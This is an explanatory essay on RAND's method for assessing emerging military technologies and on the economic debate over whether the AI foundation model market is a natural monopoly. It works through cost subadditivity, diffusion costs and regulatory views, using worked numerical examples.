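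The third task is to account for what rivals are doing. Several weeks after the workshop, the team sends its draft to the intelligence agencies and goes through it with them in a two-hour video call. The agencies can correct the assessment using secret information, including details of countermeasures that a rival has or plans to buy. As an example of what can go wrong without this step, Schmid and colleagues note that RAND analysts in the 1950s did not know that Soviet Bison and Bear bombers had unreliable engines, and so overestimated the Soviet ability to carry out a nuclear attack.

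Quantum key distribution is an example of how the parts of the assessment fit together. It uses quantum physics to share encryption keys in a way that reveals any eavesdropper. In the first task, the team found that China was the clear world leader, having sent keys between a satellite and the ground and through optical fibre. The workshop then found that the technology offers little military advantage to either side, which a count of papers and patents might not have shown. It protects a signal from interception but not from disruption, a major problem in many important missions, and there are good alternatives, such as giving both ends the same secret key in advance. The team therefore concluded that China's lead has little military importance in the near or medium term.

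The example explains the method well but is weak evidence that it works, because the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already concluded in 2019 that quantum key distribution was not ready for military use. A surprising workshop conclusion that later turned out to be right would be a stronger test. The scores also depend on who attends, and Schmid and colleagues describe the workshop findings as insight into the defence community's priorities, not as definitive.

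They carried out the process 17 times in 18 months, on subjects from biotechnology to AI, which at least shows that it is practical. They also advise updating the results, since the technology and the security situation will change. One remaining weakness is that each assessment covers a single field, so it cannot compare technologies from different fields that might do the same job. Participants noticed a similar problem at the workshop session on hypersonic weapons, where some wanted to discuss subsonic munitions too because these could carry out many of the same missions.

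## Is the market for AI foundation models a natural monopoly?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models. In *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024), Schmid and his RAND colleagues Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk set out a way to test whether the economics of this market favour a single supplier. Sytsma is an economist who also works on trade and supply chains, according to Poynter's *Tobias Sytsma*.

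A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses, such as chatbots, medical image analysis or autonomous driving. The study covers pre-trained models, which have had general training but have not yet been adapted to a particular use. Its examples are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

### What makes a monopoly natural

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. Economists call this condition cost subadditivity. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two firms would divide that quantity into Q₁ and Q₂, costs are subadditive when, however the firms divide it,

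C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that training a model costs 100 and serving customers costs 1 per unit. One firm can serve 100 units for 200. Two firms serving 50 units each would both have to train a model, so together they would spend 300. If their models are identical and they compete until the price falls to 1, neither firm recovers the 100 it spent on training. One will probably leave the market, and the survivor can then raise its price.

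The saving in this example comes from economies of scale, which means that the average cost falls as a firm produces more, here from 3 per unit at 50 units to 2 at 100. Economies of scope are savings from making several products together. If one trained model can power both a translation service and a coding tool, a firm that sells both pays for training only once.

High training costs do not guarantee a natural monopoly, because serving costs may rise. Suppose a chip shortage makes each firm pay 5 for every unit after its fiftieth. One firm would then spend 400 to serve 100 units, while two firms would still spend 300.

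The size of the market also matters. With the original costs and demand for 10,000 units, one firm would spend 10,100 and two would together spend 10,200. This market is still a natural monopoly by the strict definition, but the second firm adds only 1 percent to the total cost, and customers might pay that to have a choice.

### The RAND study's criteria

Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk first establish general criteria for a natural monopoly and describe how companies make foundation models. They then adapt the criteria to that process and apply them to the market as it stood in 2024.

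Two of the criteria are economies of scale and economies of scope. A third is product homogeneity, or how interchangeable rival products are, since one firm cannot simply replace another if customers want different things from each. The fourth is sunk costs, which make entry risky because a firm cannot recover them if it leaves the market. The fifth is network effects, which occur when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it.

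A company needs computing power, data, algorithms and skilled staff to make a foundation model. The three researchers class computing power for training, training data, and research and development as fixed costs. The main variable cost is inference, the computing needed to answer each request, which they treat as less significant. They also expect close ties between the large model developers and the owners of computing power to make entry harder for new firms.

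Monopolies can cause high prices, poor quality, limited availability and little innovation. Economists and lawyers disagree about whether the market for foundation models is heading toward monopoly, and much of their argument concerns these effects.

### Scale, scope and network effects

In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, mainly because of economies of scale. OpenAI had spent an estimated $100 million or more on training GPT-4, while answering a single question cost very little. They noted that a single producer would in principle be most efficient, because companies that train large models for the same tasks duplicate each other's spending, but that this producer would have a great deal of market power. They expected intense competition among less advanced models, which companies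 can build with cheaper chips and less specialised engineers.

They also expected very large economies of scope, because the same language model can plan a holiday and find errors in computer code. This helps explain why the leading companies sell general assistants, but not why there should be only one such company, since several can each spread the cost of a model over many products.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib take the opposite view, arguing that training costs are small compared with the market a good model can serve. They put the cost of running ChatGPT for its users at perhaps $5 billion, compared with a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5. OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. On those figures, if a second company trained its own model and split the customers with OpenAI, the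 total cost would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion, an increase of 17 percent, compared with 50 percent in the invented example.

These figures also suggest that inference is no longer a minor cost for a popular chatbot. But staying in the market involves fixed costs beyond the price of one training run. Vipra and Korinek note that published estimates usually omit the trial runs before the final one, and Goldstein and Salib themselves attribute the leading companies' losses largely to research, development and growth. If research brought the fixed cost to $5 billion, the second company would again add 50 percent.

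In the Technology Policy Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Competition Policy with Catherine Tucker*, Tucker, an economist, describes the present combination of high fixed and high marginal costs as temporary. She is optimistic that costs will return to the very low levels usual in digital markets. However, if inference became cheap while training stayed expensive, fixed costs would again make up most of the total, strengthening the case for a natural monopoly.

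Network effects matter less to this disagreement. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman had argued that a popular model collects more data from its users, which improves the model and attracts more users. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek thought this effect was minor. Goldstein and Salib think it has become weaker since, because companies now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Developers therefore need good problems and simulated environments more than records of conversations. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could become important again, for example if a model had to learn an electrician's work by directing a person through it.

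### Are the models interchangeable?

In the first version of their paper, in 2023, Vipra and Korinek described OpenAI as far ahead. When they revised it a little over a year later as *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), they reported "fierce competition", with 16 laboratories offering models better than the original GPT-4.

They measured how close the leaders were with a public ranking, LMSYS, in which people see two models' answers to the same request and choose the better one. The ranking converts the difference between two scores, Δ, into the probability that the higher-scoring model wins:

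P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

In November 2024, OpenAI's best model scored 1,340 and Google's scored 1,303. With that 37-point lead, OpenAI's model had about a 55 percent chance of beating Google's. Its chance of beating Anthropic's model, which was in fourth place, was still only 58 percent.

Korinek and Vipra conclude that the models were close substitutes. Goldstein and Salib stress the differences between them, such as Claude's manner or its skill at writing code, and expect some customers to keep paying for more than one. The ranking cannot show whether the models are close substitutes, because two models would each win about half the time whether they were nearly identical or one were much better at mathematics and the other much better at prose.

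If the models are close substitutes, they meet the homogeneity criterion, but the immediate effect is intense price competition. Korinek and Vipra compare the market to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling the same product undercut each other until the price just covers the cost of one more unit. They note that many observers thought the leading laboratories' prices barely covered their variable costs. Companies cannot pay for training indefinitely at such prices, so the intense competition of 2024 could have been a step toward concentration.

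### How quickly followers catch up

The most important disagreement is about diffusion, a central subject of Schmid's earlier research. Goldstein and Salib argue that a company can match a leading model cheaply about six months after its release. Their main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company, which reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was much better than GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million, and only slightly behind OpenAI's best model at the time.

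They give two reasons to expect this to continue. First, the research group Epoch AI estimated that better techniques halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance every eight months. Second, performance rises slowly with computing power, following a power law. For illustration, suppose performance is proportional to computing power raised to the power of 0.1. A company with a tenth of the computing power would then reach 79 percent of the leader's performance.

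The claim about six months is weaker than the claim that followers eventually catch up. If costs halve every eight months, matching a model that cost $100 million would cost about $60 million after six months. GPT-4 was about 21 months old when V3 appeared, and at that rate the cost would have fallen to $16 million. DeepSeek's figure is lower still, but it excludes the research that made the cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also excludes such costs, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's method. This is a good reply for a company content to copy V3, but a company that wants to match each new leading model has to keep paying for research.

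Epoch AI also found that training costs for the largest models were doubling every eight months. If both trends continued for two years, matching a model that costs 100 today would cost 12.5, while training a new leading model would cost 800. Both sides of the debate could then cite good evidence, one using the falling cost of catching up and the other the rising cost of leading.

Much therefore depends on how much customers will pay for the best model. Followers can hold down prices across the market if last year's performance is good enough for most customers, but leaders can charge more for valuable work that only the newest models can do, until someone catches up. Goldstein and Salib accept this but expect followers to catch up quickly. In November 2026, Ahmed raised the possibility of a gap of up to nine months between American and Chinese models, which would mean catching up takes longer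 than they suggest.

A lead could also reinforce itself. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, a wiki summary of the 2024 paper, describes an "intelligence feedback loop" in which a laboratory uses its best internal model to develop the next one faster than its rivals can. Followers would then fall further behind with each generation. Goldstein and Salib's two reasons do not rule this out, because they concern the cost of catching up with a model that isn't improving.

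### The market in 2026

So far no company has secured a monopoly. According to Goldstein and Salib, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each plausibly had the world's best model at some point in the past two to three years. Korinek and Vipra noted earlier that xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 and had far more money than its new rivals, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

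But these examples show only that companies with enormous funds can enter the market. OpenAI raised $110 billion in its February 2026 funding round. The computing power used for frontier models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year over the past 15 years, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural network effects scaling and market structure in artificial intelligence*. Korinek and Vipra argue that rising costs reduce the number of companies a market of a given size can support, although growth in the market offsets this. If customers together pay M more than it costs to serve them, and each company has fixed costs of F, at most M ÷ F companies can survive. A few companies can therefore stay at the frontier only if M grows about as fast as F.

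The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026). The paper also warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more tokens, the small pieces of text that companies usually charge for. If the price per token falls by 80 percent, a task that needs five times as many tokens costs the same as before, and one that needs ten times as many costs twice as much.

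Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* argues that predictions of monopoly have gone beyond the evidence, and that lasting market power and proven harm to competition remain hard to find. This is a fair description of the market so far, but weaker evidence about the future, because digital platforms also competed fiercely in the 2000s before a few came to dominate. Falling prices are ambiguous too, since companies may be selling cheaply to win customers they hope to charge more later. The market in 2026 looks more like a small group of leaders with many followers than a monopoly, an outcome Vipra and Korinek had allowed for in 2023.

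### Regulation

Outside his RAND research, Schmid appears to have made no public statement on AI regulation, safety or alignment.

Vipra and Korinek want competition authorities to keep the market open to new firms by watching for prices set below cost and for companies that use their models to take over neighbouring markets. They also suggest regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with rules on price, access and quality, including safety. They argue that a company with less competition might take more care, since rivals may release models too early to stay ahead. But they also warn that if much of the economy relied on one model, a single fault could damage many industries at once.

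Goldstein and Salib would leave the market alone for now, even if it turned out to be a natural monopoly. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to push them but can still profit from what they invent. A leading developer earns high profits until followers catch up, and then it has to improve again. A regulated monopoly would avoid the cost of duplicate training runs, but companies would try fewer research ideas, and even experts cannot tell in advance which will work.

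Their advice depends on followers continuing to catch up, and it deliberately leaves out the markets for chips and cloud computing, which they agree look more concentrated. Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk expected barriers to entry to rise in those markets, and *Antitrust & AI supply chains* also discusses the risk that firms extend their power from one layer of the industry to another. In 2023, for example, Microsoft was both a major investor in OpenAI and its exclusive cloud provider. Such ties do not always reduce competition, though. Google designs chips for its own models, which Goldstein and Salib count as a new challenge to Nvidia, which had come close to a monopoly.
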